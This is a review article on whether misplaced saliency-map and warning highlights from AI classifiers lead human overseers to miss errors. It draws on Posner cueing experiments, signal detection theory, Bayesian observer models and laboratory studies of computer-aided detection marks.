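# Do misplaced AI explanation highlights mislead human overseers? The evidence from invalid cues in visual search

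## Cues, explanation highlights and the ways they go wrong

In the psychology of attention, a cue is a signal, received before or during a search, about where a target is or whether there is one. Cues make people faster and more accurate when they point to the right place, but slower and more prone to error when they point to the wrong one. Psychologists have measured both effects since at least the 1970s.

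People who check the work of AI systems now see something very like a cue on their screens. An image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "tumour" or "faulty" to a picture, often comes with an overlay on the areas that most influenced the label. Language models can colour the words that support an answer. The overseer, the person who accepts or rejects the output, sees these highlights while deciding. Some highlights land in the wrong place, which raises the question of whether they mislead overseers as misplaced cues mislead people in cueing experiments. Researchers in the two fields use different tasks and sometimes use the same word for different things, so the terms need care.

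### The cueing task

The standard laboratory procedure is named after Michael Posner, the psychologist whose group developed it. A participant looks at the centre of a screen. A cue appears, such as an arrow at the centre or a box around one of the target's possible locations. Up to about a second later, the target appears and the participant presses a key as quickly as possible. A valid cue indicates where the target will appear, an invalid cue indicates somewhere else, and a neutral cue gives no information about location. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) describes a version in which half the trials were neutral and 80% of the arrows on the other trials were valid. This percentage, called the cue validity, gives participants a reason to follow the arrow.

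*Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) reported the basic result that people detect a signal sooner when a cue has indicated where it will occur, even if their eyes stay still. Psychologists call shifting attention without moving the eyes covert attention.

Earlier experiments had compared valid trials with invalid ones and stopped there. As Woodman explains, that difference cannot show whether the valid cue helped or the invalid cue hurt. The neutral condition separates the two. Myres, Christensen and Lundwall (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between genes and reflexive attention*, give the usual arithmetic for response times:

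- benefit = neutral time − valid time
- cost = invalid time − neutral time

*Electrical Neuroimaging Reveals Timing of Attentional Control Activity in Human Brain* (Green and McDonald, 2008) describes a brain-imaging experiment that is a useful example because it included valid, invalid and neutral cues and measured both speed and accuracy. Each trial began with coloured squares at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds. One colour, when present, pointed to the left, right or upper location, and it was right 80% of the time. On a fifth of trials that colour was missing, so the cue was neutral. Nine hundred milliseconds after the cue appeared, five bars flashed at one of the three locations for 50 milliseconds before a checkerboard covered them. Participants reported whether the bars were horizontal or vertical.

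Green and McDonald analysed data from eleven participants, who were right on 79% of trials after a valid cue, 75% after a neutral one and 69% after an invalid one. Their response times were 674, 714 and 755 milliseconds. Compared with a neutral cue, a valid cue therefore raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and sped up responses by 40 milliseconds, while an invalid cue lowered accuracy by 6 points and slowed responses by 41 milliseconds. The researchers adjusted the brightness of the bars from trial to trial to hold overall accuracy at 75%, so only the differences mean much here. They are reliable but small. The task also limited the harm a wrong cue could do, because a target appeared on every trial, at one of three outlined places, and nobody had to decide whether to go on looking.

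### From cueing to search

An overseer's job usually looks more like visual search, in which the target may be anywhere among many other objects. Woodman uses the example of finding a child in a yellow shirt in a scene full of yellow objects. When a combination of two features, such as red and vertical, distinguishes the target, each extra object on the screen adds roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search. Outside tightly controlled experiments, people also move their eyes, so a wrong cue can misdirect their gaze as well as their attention.

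*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* treats item-by-item search as a series of the attention shifts that the Posner cueing task measures one at a time. In each shift, the searcher disengages attention from the current item, moves it, and engages it on the next. This is a reason to expect cueing results to carry over to search, but searchers must also decide when to stop, which the Posner task doesn't require.

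Deciding when to stop searching is difficult because nothing on the screen signals that a target is absent. A bright orange dot among green ones can be obvious at a glance, but, as *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* points out, a display without a target has nothing to stand out, and people still answer "absent" quickly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) starts from models in which a searcher answers "absent" on reaching a quitting threshold before finding anything. Feedback about missed targets lets people raise or lower the threshold to suit the task. Real searches rarely provide such feedback, so people mostly know only about the targets they found.

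The threshold trades time saved against targets missed, which makes response times harder to interpret. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* discusses an experiment in which larger displays seemed to slow people less than expected, probably because they were giving up before they found the target. *Satisfaction of search* describes a more natural image inspection task in which participants searched each scene for about 13 seconds on average. Unless they had found two targets, they had to end the trial without knowing whether one remained. Under those conditions, a wrong cue could do far more harm than a 41-millisecond delay. Someone who checks the marked spot, finds nothing and moves on misses the target altogether but is recorded as responding quickly. Why a wrong cue might make people stop searching sooner is a theoretical question.

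### How a highlight gets onto the screen

A classifier scores each possible label for an image. If the overseer sees only the highest-scoring label, that label is an indirect cue, because it signals that a target is present but not where it is. A highlight marks a location, so it is a direct cue.

For image classifiers, the highlight normally comes from a separate program that runs after the classifier and produces a saliency map, an overlay of the areas that most influenced the score. Grad-CAM is a widely used method. Inside the classifier, each layer holds a stack of grids called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, set out the calculation. For each feature map $F^k$, Grad-CAM works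 out how much the score $y$ for the chosen label would change if the value at each position changed slightly, and averages this over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

Software either stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it, or draws a box around an area. A box has the advantage of leaving the target uncovered.

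This calculation does not use the true position of the tumour or fault. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) note in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* that different methods can give strikingly different maps for the same classifier.

### Five outcomes and the overseer's two errors

Müller and colleagues simulated quality control in a chocolate factory and sorted the behaviour of a classifier with highlights into five outcomes. Four are the usual combinations of target present or absent with a right or wrong label. In the fifth, the misplaced highlight, the classifier correctly reports a target but highlights an area that does not contain it.

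The overseer can err by accepting a wrong output, which researchers often call overreliance, or by rejecting a right one, which they often call underreliance. These errors are easy to confuse with omission errors (failing to report a target that is there) and commission errors (reporting one that is not), but the two pairs do not correspond exactly.

| Outcome | Target | Classifier's label | Highlight | Error open to the overseer |
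|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Present | Target | On the target | Rejects a right output (omission) |
| Correct rejection | Absent | No target | None | Rejects a right output (commission) |
| Miss | Present | No target | Usually none | Accepts a wrong output (omission) |
| False alarm | Absent | Target | On an innocent area | Accepts a wrong output (commission) |
| Misplaced highlight | Present | Target | On an innocent area | Rejects a right output (omission) |

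The table implies that an overseer who blindly agrees with the classifier gets the misplaced-highlight cases right, because the label is correct. The overseer at risk is the one who checks inside the box, sees nothing wrong and concludes that the classifier has raised a false alarm. So if misplaced highlights cause missed targets, the harm comes from trusting the highlight's location while distrusting the label, which is an unusual kind of overreliance. A misplaced highlight also looks like a false alarm at first, since in both cases the image is labelled as containing a target and the box surrounds nothing of interest. The overseer can tell them apart only by searching the rest of the image, which is the work the highlight was supposed to save.

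### Wrong about the image, or wrong about the model

So far, "misplaced" has referred to a mismatch between a highlight and the world. A highlight can also misrepresent the model's behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be faithful even when the model relied on something it should have ignored.

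Either failure can occur without the other. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering that region barely changes the prediction. A faithful map may also show that the model relies on a confounder, an image feature that happens to occur alongside the disease.

In the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, the baseline classifier named the type of tumour correctly in about 94% of test images, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27%. For pituitary tumours, the figures were 95% and 7%. The peak measure is strict, since a peak just outside the tumour's outline counts as a failure, but even so, only 11% of the total saliency lay within the outlines. Earlier work had shown that a program can predict tumour type in this dataset from non-tumour information, including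 the choice of slice. Some of the maps that peak outside the tumour may therefore correctly show that the classifier used such information, though the study does not establish whether they do.

Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. In a deletion test, researchers remove the parts of an image in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order. A faster fall or recovery in confidence indicates a more faithful map. When Akter and colleagues retrained their classifier to give more consistent maps, the peak fell inside the tumour more often (36%). The insertion score also improved, but the deletion score got worse and a third faithfulness score did not change. Scores also depend on how researchers remove the parts. On breast scans, Poolpol and colleagues found that every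 saliency method scored about the same as a random ranking when they blacked out patches of the image, but the best methods clearly beat the random ranking when they blocked the patches inside the model instead.

The overseer's search should depend on where the mark is relative to the target, since the eye lands in the same spot whether or not the map is faithful. Faithfulness matters for what the overseer should conclude. A misplaced highlight is evidence that the classifier got the right answer for a bad reason if the highlight is faithful, but if it is unfaithful, the explanation software is at fault and the classifier may be sound. The overseer cannot tell which is the case by looking at the screen.

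### Evidence highlights and warning highlights

Highlights also differ in what they are meant to mark. An evidence highlight marks what the model relied on. In *HoT* (2025), users saw a language model's answer with the supporting facts highlighted and judged whether the answer was right. A warning highlight marks a possible error. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional editors correcting machine translations saw highlights on suspected errors.

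This distinction is barely noticeable in visual inspection. If a classifier labels a product faulty because of a scratch, the scratch is both the evidence for the label and the problem the inspector is looking for. With text, the two kinds of highlight can direct attention to different places. The evidence for an answer may be sound while the mistake is in an unmarked step of the reasoning, so even an accurate evidence highlight may draw the reader away from the error. A warning highlight is closer to the cue in a search experiment, because it is meant to mark the target.

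Warning highlights can also mislead users about the text left unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring a language model's uncertainty phrase by phrase, cautions that users may reasonably assume unmarked text has been checked when it hasn't. The method's uncertainty scores are lowest for confident fabrications, where the model repeats the same false claim every time, so some of the worst errors would be unmarked.

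### Sensitivity and criterion

A raw error rate mixes two things: how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, and how readily that person says "yes". Signal detection theory separates them. It needs the hit rate $H$ (how often people say "yes" when the target is there) and the false alarm rate $FA$ (how often they say it when the target is not). The function $z$ converts each rate into a distance on a standard bell curve. Then

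$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero when a person cannot tell the two cases apart and grows as they get better at it. The criterion, $c$, is positive for someone who leans towards "no" and negative for someone who leans towards "yes". In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual in a display. Of those whose display had an extra object, 71% said yes, compared with about 7% of those whose display had none. That gives a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of 0.45, so people noticed a good deal but were cautious about saying so.

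A cue might change either sensitivity or the criterion. If a highlight only makes people readier to report a fault, omission errors fall and commission errors rise, but people don't see faults any better. This question dates back to the early cueing task, when Posner and colleagues considered whether a lower criterion at the expected location could describe their results and thought that description inadequate.

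The same formulas apply to an overseer's judgement of an AI system. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a $d'$ of only about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards ignoring it. These figures cover cases where a person's own judgement conflicted with the advice, and an overseer who sees a highlight before forming a view may well be easier to sway. In four of the datasets, the AI explained its answer in some conditions,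 and Berger and colleagues found that this made no clear overall difference to sensitivity or criterion.

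## Theory: why a wrong cue should cost, and what the comparison assumes

Theories of cueing still differ on Posner and colleagues' question of whether a cue changes how well people see or only how readily they say "yes". In one theory, attention improves perception at the cued place and worsens it everywhere else. In a rival theory, people see equally well at cued and uncued places but give more weight to evidence from the cued one. In longer searches, a cue may also change when people give up. All three accounts predict that wrong cues cause missed targets, but they differ on how often and on what would prevent the misses.

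### Better perception at the cued place

The first account, which psychologists call selective perception, treats attention as a spotlight, or as a limited supply of processing that people can direct to one place only by withdrawing it from others. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, note that experiments have found that people detect fainter stimuli, resolve finer detail and tell similar stimuli apart more easily at attended places. If perception gets worse at other places as a result, an invalid cue lowers sensitivity (d′) where the target is.

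This kind of loss matters most in brief glimpses. An overseer who later looks straight at a fault sees it a second time, now with attention in the right place. In an inspection lasting several seconds, selective perception alone could cause a miss only if the overseer never looked directly at the fault, or looked so briefly that the second view didn't help.

### Unequal weighting of the evidence

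A wrong cue can also cause errors without affecting a person's perception. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002) showed this in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm* with a Bayesian observer, a mathematical model that optimally combines visual evidence with known probabilities.

Suppose that half of all trials contain a target, in one of two places. Each place produces an internal response, a number that measures how much the place looks like it holds a target. The responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for an empty place and d′ for the target's place. Let $x_c$ be the response at the cued place, $x_u$ the response at the uncued place and $v$ the cue validity. The Bayesian observer answers "present" if

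$$v\,e^{\,d'x_c - d'^2/2} + (1-v)\,e^{\,d'x_u - d'^2/2} > 1$$

Each exponential is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that response with a target in that place divided by its probability without one. The observer multiplies each ratio by the chance that a target, if there is one, is in that place. The 1 on the right is there because a trial is as likely to contain a target as not. Because d′ is the same for both places, the cue has no effect on perception in this model.

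If a cue is always right, a target-like response at the uncued place can only be noise. Counting it can only produce false alarms, so the best policy is to give that place no weight. If the cue is right 80% of the time, the best policy is to give the uncued place less weight than the cued one by requiring stronger evidence from it.

To see the effect on missed targets, let d′ = 2 and fix the response at the empty place at its mean of 0. With an uninformative cue (v = 0.5), the observer says "present" when the response at the target's place exceeds 1.31, which happens on 75% of target-present trials. The table gives the results for more reliable cues. Benefits and costs are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded values.

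| Cue validity | Response needed at cued place | Response needed at uncued place | Hit rate, valid cue | Hit rate, invalid cue | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.31 | 1.31 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 1.75 | 82% | 60% | 6 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 2.09 | 83% | 47% | 8 | 29 |
| 95% | 1.02 | 2.43 | 84% | 33% | 8 | 42 |

As cue validity rises, the benefit of a correct cue soon levels off. Even a perfect cue would raise the hit rate to only 84%, because some targets produce weak responses wherever they are. The harm from a wrong cue keeps growing, and at 95% validity the observer misses two thirds of the targets that the cue fails to mark.

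These misses are consistent with rational use of the cue. The average hit rate over valid and invalid trials rises from 75% with an uninformative cue to 77% at 80% validity and 81% at 95%, because the growing rarity of invalid trials more than offsets the lower hit rate on them. An overseer who misses a fault outside a usually reliable box may therefore be using the box as well as anyone could.

Fixing the response at the empty place at 0 is a simplification. In practice that response varies, and noise at the cued place sometimes leads the observer to say "present" when the target is in the other place, which is correct but for the wrong reason. With this noise included, the hit rate after an invalid cue at 95% validity is about 46% instead of 33%, and the hit rate after a neutral cue is about 79%. The cost falls to roughly 33 points, but it still grows with validity long after the benefit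 has leveled off.

A wrong cue also does more harm when the target is harder to see, because the cue has more influence when the evidence is weak. With an 80% valid cue and the empty place again held at 0, a wrong cue lowers performance by 24 points for a faint target (d′ = 1) and by 6 to 7 points for a clear one (d′ = 3).

*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) provides an extreme example of learned reliance. The researchers trained an artificial network to detect changes in the orientation of one of four stimuli. They trained one version with a cue that was always right. When they tested that version with invalid cues, it detected roughly 15% of 10-degree changes, compared with roughly 50% when the change was at the cued place. When the cue was right only 25% of the time, which is chance with four places, the cueing effect mostly disappeared.

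### What people use from each place

Selective perception and unequal weighting can both produce the gap in people's hit rates, so we cannot tell them apart from hit rates alone. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey therefore examined what visual information people used at each location.

Four trained observers each completed 12,500 trials. On each trial, a square appeared for 150 milliseconds around one of two places, to the left or right of the screen's centre. Two soft-edged blobs then appeared in those places for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes to the square. The blobs were covered in random visual noise that was new on every trial. On half the trials one blob, the target, had slightly higher contrast, and the observer had to say whether a target was present. When there was a target, the square had marked its location 80% of the time.

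The analysis used the observers' false alarms. If someone reports a target on a trial without one, something in the noise must have looked like a target. Averaging the noise over about 1,600 such trials cancels out the random speckle and leaves the pattern that pushed the observer towards "yes". The researchers made one of these averages, called a classification image, for the cued place and one for the uncued place. If attention improves perception by tuning it to the target, the two images should differ in shape. If attention only changes the weights, they should differ only in strength.

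All four observers had stronger images at the cued place. After the researchers rescaled the images to equal strength, they found no significant difference in shape. The statistical test could have missed a small difference, so they also simulated observers who had the measured shapes but weighted both places equally. The simulated gaps in hit rate between valid and invalid trials ranged from −4 to +2 percentage points, compared with 11 to 23 points for the real observers.

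The researchers also used the strength of the images to estimate how much weight each person gave to the cued place. The estimates were 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, close to the ideal of 0.8, and people with higher weights had larger cueing effects. A model in which the observer attends to only one place per trial, choosing the cued one 80% of the time, predicted a gap of about 44 points, far larger than any observer's.

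This is strong evidence for weighting in one simple task. But the study had no neutral cue, so it cannot show how much of each person's gap came from valid cues helping and how much from invalid cues hurting. Shimozaki, Eckstein and Abbey (2003) tested three observers over a wide range of target strengths in *Comparison of two weighted integration models for the cueing task*. Weighted likelihoods, as in the rule above, fitted the observers' answers better than a simple weighted sum of the responses.

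Weighting doesn't require conscious calculation. *Rethinking human visual attention* (Eckstein, Mack and colleagues, 2013) compared people, monkeys and honeybees on similar cueing tasks. All three species used the cue, the bees least, and all three showed a smaller cueing effect than the Bayesian observer. A simpler rule that adds a fixed bonus to the response from the cued place came close to the Bayesian observer's performance. *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks* (Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, 2024) reported that artificial networks trained only to detect targets also learned to favour the cued place. The networks had no attention mechanism, and making them smaller did not change the effect.

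### The evidence for selective perception

Invalid cues sometimes worsen performance even when weighting can't explain the effect. Suppose a second cue, which is always right, marks the place to judge. The observer no longer has to allow for a target in the other place, so a Bayesian observer would ignore the first cue. If people still do worse after an invalid first cue, that cue must have affected how well they took in the stimulus.

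Dosher and Lu (2000) used a report cue of this kind in *Noise Exclusion in Spatial Attention*. The first cue was valid on 62.5% of trials, and its validity had a large effect on people's judgements of orientation, specifically when visual noise covered the stimulus. Dosher and Lu concluded that attention helps to exclude noise at the attended place. Chapman and Denison regard it as a sign of real limits on processing that invalid first cues still impair people's judgements despite a report cue. They would not expect Srivastava and colleagues' kind of network to show this impairment, because it gains nothing from using the first cue when the report cue is fully reliable.

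How far each account applies seems to depend on how much processing the stimulus needs. *Endogenous cueing effects for detection can be accounted for by a decision* (Johnson, Palmer and colleagues, 2020) tested a very simple judgement, whether a striped patch tilted left or right. In one condition, a cue indicated where the patch was likely to appear. In the other, people knew the location, and the cue indicated at which of two moments, 2.1 seconds apart, the patch was likely to appear. That gap gives people ample time to attend to both moments, so selective perception predicts no cueing effect in the second condition. The effect was almost the same in both conditions, 8 percentage points in the first and 7 in the second, which favours weighting.

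The result for words was very different. In *Evidence from partially valid cueing that words are processed serially* (Johnson, Palmer and colleagues, 2022), two words appeared for about 17 milliseconds, one above and one below the centre of the screen. One belonged to a target category such as clothing or transport, and people had to say which category it was. A string of consonants then replaced each word, to stop people from turning to the second word after reading the first. Accuracy was 77.8% after a valid cue but 50.8% after an invalid one, about what people would get by guessing (50%). When the consonants came about a second later, accuracy rose to 96.1% after a valid cue and 75.6% after an invalid one, so extra time recovered much of the loss but not all of it.

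A cue can also change perception and weighting together. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (Banerjee, Grover and colleagues, 2019), 30 people saw four striped patches and an arrow, then reported which patch, if any, had changed orientation. Two thirds of the changes occurred at the patch the arrow indicated. People were more sensitive to changes there (perception) and readier to report them (weighting). Ten of the participants also completed a neutral version. Compared with that version, the arrow mainly improved sensitivity at the cued patch, but it made people both readier to report changes there and clearly less ready to report them elsewhere. Readiness also followed the probability of a change at each patch, whereas sensitivity was about equal at all the uncued ones. On these results, most of the harm done by a wrong arrow comes from weighting.

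People follow arrows voluntarily, but a sudden, conspicuous mark at the edge of vision, such as a box on an image, draws attention by itself. *Dissociable sensitivity and bias mechanisms mediate behavioral effects of exogenous attention* found that such marks strongly reduced sensitivity at other locations. *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation* notes that the effects of this involuntary attention do not vary with cue validity. A bright box might therefore do some harm even to an overseer who has learned to distrust it. But these effects peak at about 120 milliseconds and soon fade, so they probably contribute little to errors in an inspection that lasts several seconds.

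### A changed stopping rule

The experiments so far used displays that vanished almost at once, or gave people little reason to go on searching. When people can keep looking, a highlight could cause misses by lowering their quitting threshold. An overseer could then miss the target even if perception and weighting were normal at every place they examined.

Quitting early can be reasonable. Suppose half of all images contain a target, every image has a highlight, and the highlight is on the target in 80% of the images that have one. An overseer examines the marked area thoroughly and finds nothing. The chance that there is a target somewhere else is now

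$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

With 95% validity it would be about 5%. Continuing the search takes as long as before but is much less likely to find anything.

With a real classifier, highlights normally appear only when the label is "target". Let $q$ be the share of those labels that are correct, and $v$ the validity of the highlights on correctly labelled targets. After a thorough check of an empty box, the chance of a target elsewhere is

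$$\frac{q(1-v)}{q(1-v) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose v is 80%. If 90% of the positive labels are correct, an empty box leaves a 64% chance that the target is elsewhere, so the overseer should keep looking. If half of the positive labels are correct, the chance falls to 17%, and if a tenth are correct, it falls to 2%. A misplaced highlight and a false alarm both show the overseer an empty box, so people's experience of the more common error will shape how they respond to both. When false alarms are frequent, overseers have a good reason to stop at the empty box, even though they will sometimes miss a target.

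Early quitting could also be a mistake. Examining the box takes time, and someone with a rough sense of how long to spend on an image may count that time against the rest of the search. A mark might also make the search feel finished. We can't tell from theory alone how common these mistakes are, but laboratory searches with simulated marks have tested for early quitting directly.

An eye tracker could help separate the accounts. Someone who quits early responds quickly and never looks at the target. Someone who underweights the evidence may look at the target and dismiss it as unconvincing. If the problem is perception, the person misses the target while attending elsewhere and should find it on a longer look. The remedies differ because requiring a full search should reduce early quitting but would do much less for someone who sees the fault and discounts it.

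### The break-even validity

A cue that sometimes causes misses may still be worth having. Let $B$ be the benefit of a valid cue and $C$ the cost of an invalid one, both measured against no cue. Over many target-present cases, the average gain is $vB - (1-v)C$. This is positive when

$$v > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even validity. In Green and McDonald's data, valid cues raised accuracy by 4 points and invalid cues lowered it by 6, which gives a break-even validity of 60%. Their cue was valid 80% of the time, so it helped on balance.

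The formula is easy to misuse because C depends on the validity people are used to. In the table above, the break-even point is 71% for people used to an 80% valid cue, but 84% for people used to a 95% valid one. Suppose a factory tests highlights that are 80% valid and works out that anything above 71% will help. It then installs a better system with 95% validity, and its inspectors learn to rely on it. Later the product changes and validity drops to 75%. That is above the break-even point the factory calculated, but the inspectors are weighting the evidence as if validity were 95%. Until they adjust, they will find about 4 percentage points fewer faults than they would with no highlights.

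For a Bayesian observer who knows a cue's true validity, that validity is always above the break-even point (80% against 71%, 95% against 84%), and an informative cue cannot lower overall accuracy. So if highlights lower people's overall accuracy, and not just their accuracy when the highlights are misplaced, people must be misjudging how reliable the highlights are or using them badly in some other way.

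The formula also leaves out images without a target. A highlight that helps people find faults may also make them reject sound products, and those errors need to be counted separately.

### Predictions for AI highlights

Applied to an overseer checking an image, the three accounts lead to these predictions:

- Misplaced highlights should produce more omission errors than the same classifier's label without a highlight, and well-placed ones should produce fewer.
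- The harm from each misplaced highlight should grow as misplaced highlights become rarer, provided overseers have had time to learn how reliable the system is. Halving the number of misplaced highlights may therefore reduce the resulting misses by less than half.
- Misplaced highlights should do most harm when the fault is faint. An obvious fault will usually be found wherever the box is.
- Commission errors should gather inside the highlights. With an 80% valid cue in the worked example, noise alone is enough for a "present" answer about 14% of the time at the cued place and 4% at the uncued one, compared with about 9% at each when the cue is uninformative. A harmless scratch inside a box should more often pass for a fault than the same scratch outside it.
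- If early quitting is the main cause, the extra misses should come with short searches and large unexamined areas, and they should become rarer when overseers have to search the whole image.

The second prediction is the most distinctive. The weighting account implies that better highlights are safer on average but more dangerous when they fail, whereas a common-sense view would be that they are safer in every respect.

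### What the comparison assumes

These predictions carry over from the laboratory only if the overseer's task resembles a cueing task in certain ways. There are six assumptions.

1. The error has a place. A scratch does, but an omitted fact or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises may not, and then no highlight can be valid or invalid in the sense used here.

2. Finding the error is harder than recognising it. A cue saves search, so it has little to offer when the overseer can see everything at once and the difficulty lies in judging it. A doctor who has already found a mole and doesn't know whether it is malignant gains nothing from a box around it.

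3. The highlight is there to mark the error. This is true of warning highlights but, outside visual inspection, often not of evidence highlights.

4. Validity is stable, and overseers can learn it. The four observers in the 2002 experiment had 12,500 trials each, with feedback on every answer. Overseers at work may have far fewer cases and little feedback, so their trust may reflect first impressions or the supplier's advertising. Validity can also vary with the type of image, in which case a single overall figure would mislead them.

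5. Checking the marked place settles whether the error is there. The calculations about early quitting assumed a thorough check with a clear result. If a careful look at a highlighted sentence still leaves the reader unsure, the highlight has shortened the search without bringing the decision much closer.

6. The highlight persuades the overseer of nothing beyond location. In practice a highlight may also make the classifier's label seem better supported, as if someone had shown their working. Studies of text, code and agent actions put this assumption and several of the others under strain.

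A persuasive label can raise the hit rate enough to hide the harm from a misplaced highlight. In the worked example, the observer began with even odds that a target was present. Suppose instead that the classifier's label has convinced the overseer that a target is 80% likely. The right-hand side of the Bayesian rule then falls from 1 to 0.25, so much weaker evidence is enough for a "yes". With d′ = 2 and 80% validity, the overseer now detects 88% of the targets that the highlight fails to mark, compared with 75% with no AI help. An experiment that compared only these two conditions would make misplaced highlights look harmless or even useful. Detecting the harm requires a comparison with the same label and no informative highlight, where the hit rate would be 93%, or 5 points higher.

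## Laboratory searches with simulated detection marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places in an image. Its best-known use is in mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer, where researchers still disagree about whether it helps. Some suspect that the marks draw readers' attention away from cancers the software fails to mark. This is hard to check in a clinic, because nobody knows at the time which cancers a reader has missed. Psychologists have therefore built imitation CAD systems for laboratory searches, in which they know where every target is and control when a mark is wrong.

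### Marked and unmarked targets

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested 47 novices in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* The novices searched for a letter T among Ls in visual noise while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half the images contained a T. Some participants searched without marks, while for the others a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

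In the first experiment, people without marks found 81% of the targets. People with marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, so they missed unmarked targets more than twice as often as people without marks did (44% against 19%). The overall hit rate still rose to about 87% because three quarters of the targets were marked. However, sensitivity (d′) did not rise significantly, and search times were about the same with and without marks.

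The marks had little effect on these overall results but a large effect on which targets people missed. Errors became rare where the software was right and common where it was wrong, which is where a human check is supposed to be useful.

The 56% figure probably combines two situations. Some unmarked targets were in images where one or more Ls were marked, which is equivalent to a misplaced highlight. Others may have been in images with no marks, which is equivalent to the system reporting nothing.

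Eye tracking showed that people who saw marks looked at less of the display. They took no less time overall, so they presumably spent some of it inspecting the marks.

### Hard to find or hard to identify

The second experiment used targets that were easy to find but hard to tell from the distractors, so the marks could help only with deciding what an item was. The marks no longer hurt performance on unmarked targets, but they brought no clear benefit either. With about two dozen people in each experiment, a small drop could have gone unnoticed, but there was nothing like the 25-point drop in the first experiment.

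*Errors in visual search* (2025) divides misses into three kinds, which help to explain the difference. In a search error, the person never looks at the target. In a recognition error, the person looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, the person looks long enough but reaches the wrong answer. A mark in the wrong place can easily cause a search error by taking up the time or effort that would have led the person to the target. It has much less effect when the person has already found the target and is struggling to judge it. People with marks looked at less of the display in the second experiment too, but they missed no more targets than people without marks, because looking at less does harm only if the neglected area can hide a target.

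In some AI oversight tasks, the error is hard to find, such as a hairline crack on a large metal part or one harmful command in a log of several thousand. In others, such as checking a two-sentence answer, the overseer has everything in view and only has to judge it. The cueing findings predict that misplaced highlights will cause extra missed errors in the first kind of task and few or none in the second.

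When a study of AI explanations uses material that people can take in at a glance, finding no harm from misplaced highlights is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless in large images or long documents. If misplaced highlights do cause errors in such a study, the more likely reason is that they made a wrong answer look well supported.

### Reliable and unreliable cues

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked whether a wrong mark does more harm when people have reason to trust the marks. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all tested online. Each image contained twelve letters behind noise that imitated the texture of breast tissue, and a third of the images included a T.

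All participants searched the same images. One group saw no cues. For the other two groups, every image with a target had a red circle around one letter. The circle was on the target 75% of the time for the group with reliable cues and 25% of the time for the group with unreliable cues. Half of the images without a target also had a circle, always around an L. Nobody told participants how accurate the circles were. They completed 50 practice trials with feedback, then 300 trials without feedback.

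| | No cues | Unreliable cues (25%) | Reliable cues (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, circle on target | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found, circle elsewhere | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent", images with a circle | 4,448 ms | 4,511 ms | 3,282 ms |
| Time to answer "absent", images without a circle | 4,379 ms | 4,427 ms | 3,534 ms |

The no-cue group never saw circles, so its 63% covers all images with targets. Its two times are for images that had a circle in the other groups and images that did not.

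A wrong circle reduced performance by 21 percentage points when people had learned to rely on the circles and by about 1 point when they had not. This supports the prediction that each error does more harm when errors are rarer. But the test covered only two levels of validity, and neither is close to the 95% at which the theoretical harm becomes severe.

People did use the unreliable circles. When one was on the target, they found it in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds without cues and 1.5 seconds with reliable cues. So they tended to check the circled letter early, but they still found just as many targets when that letter was an L. Looking in the wrong place first was evidently not enough to cause misses. The harm seems to have depended on what people did after seeing that the circled letter wasn't the target.

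They had some reason to respond differently. In the group with reliable cues, a circle around an L left a 20% chance that a T was somewhere else, well below the 33% chance for an image picked at random. With unreliable cues the chance was 43%. Participants' own estimates at the end were 23% and 37%, which is close. (Moher and colleagues compare the estimates with 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all images with a circle, including those where the circle was on the target.)

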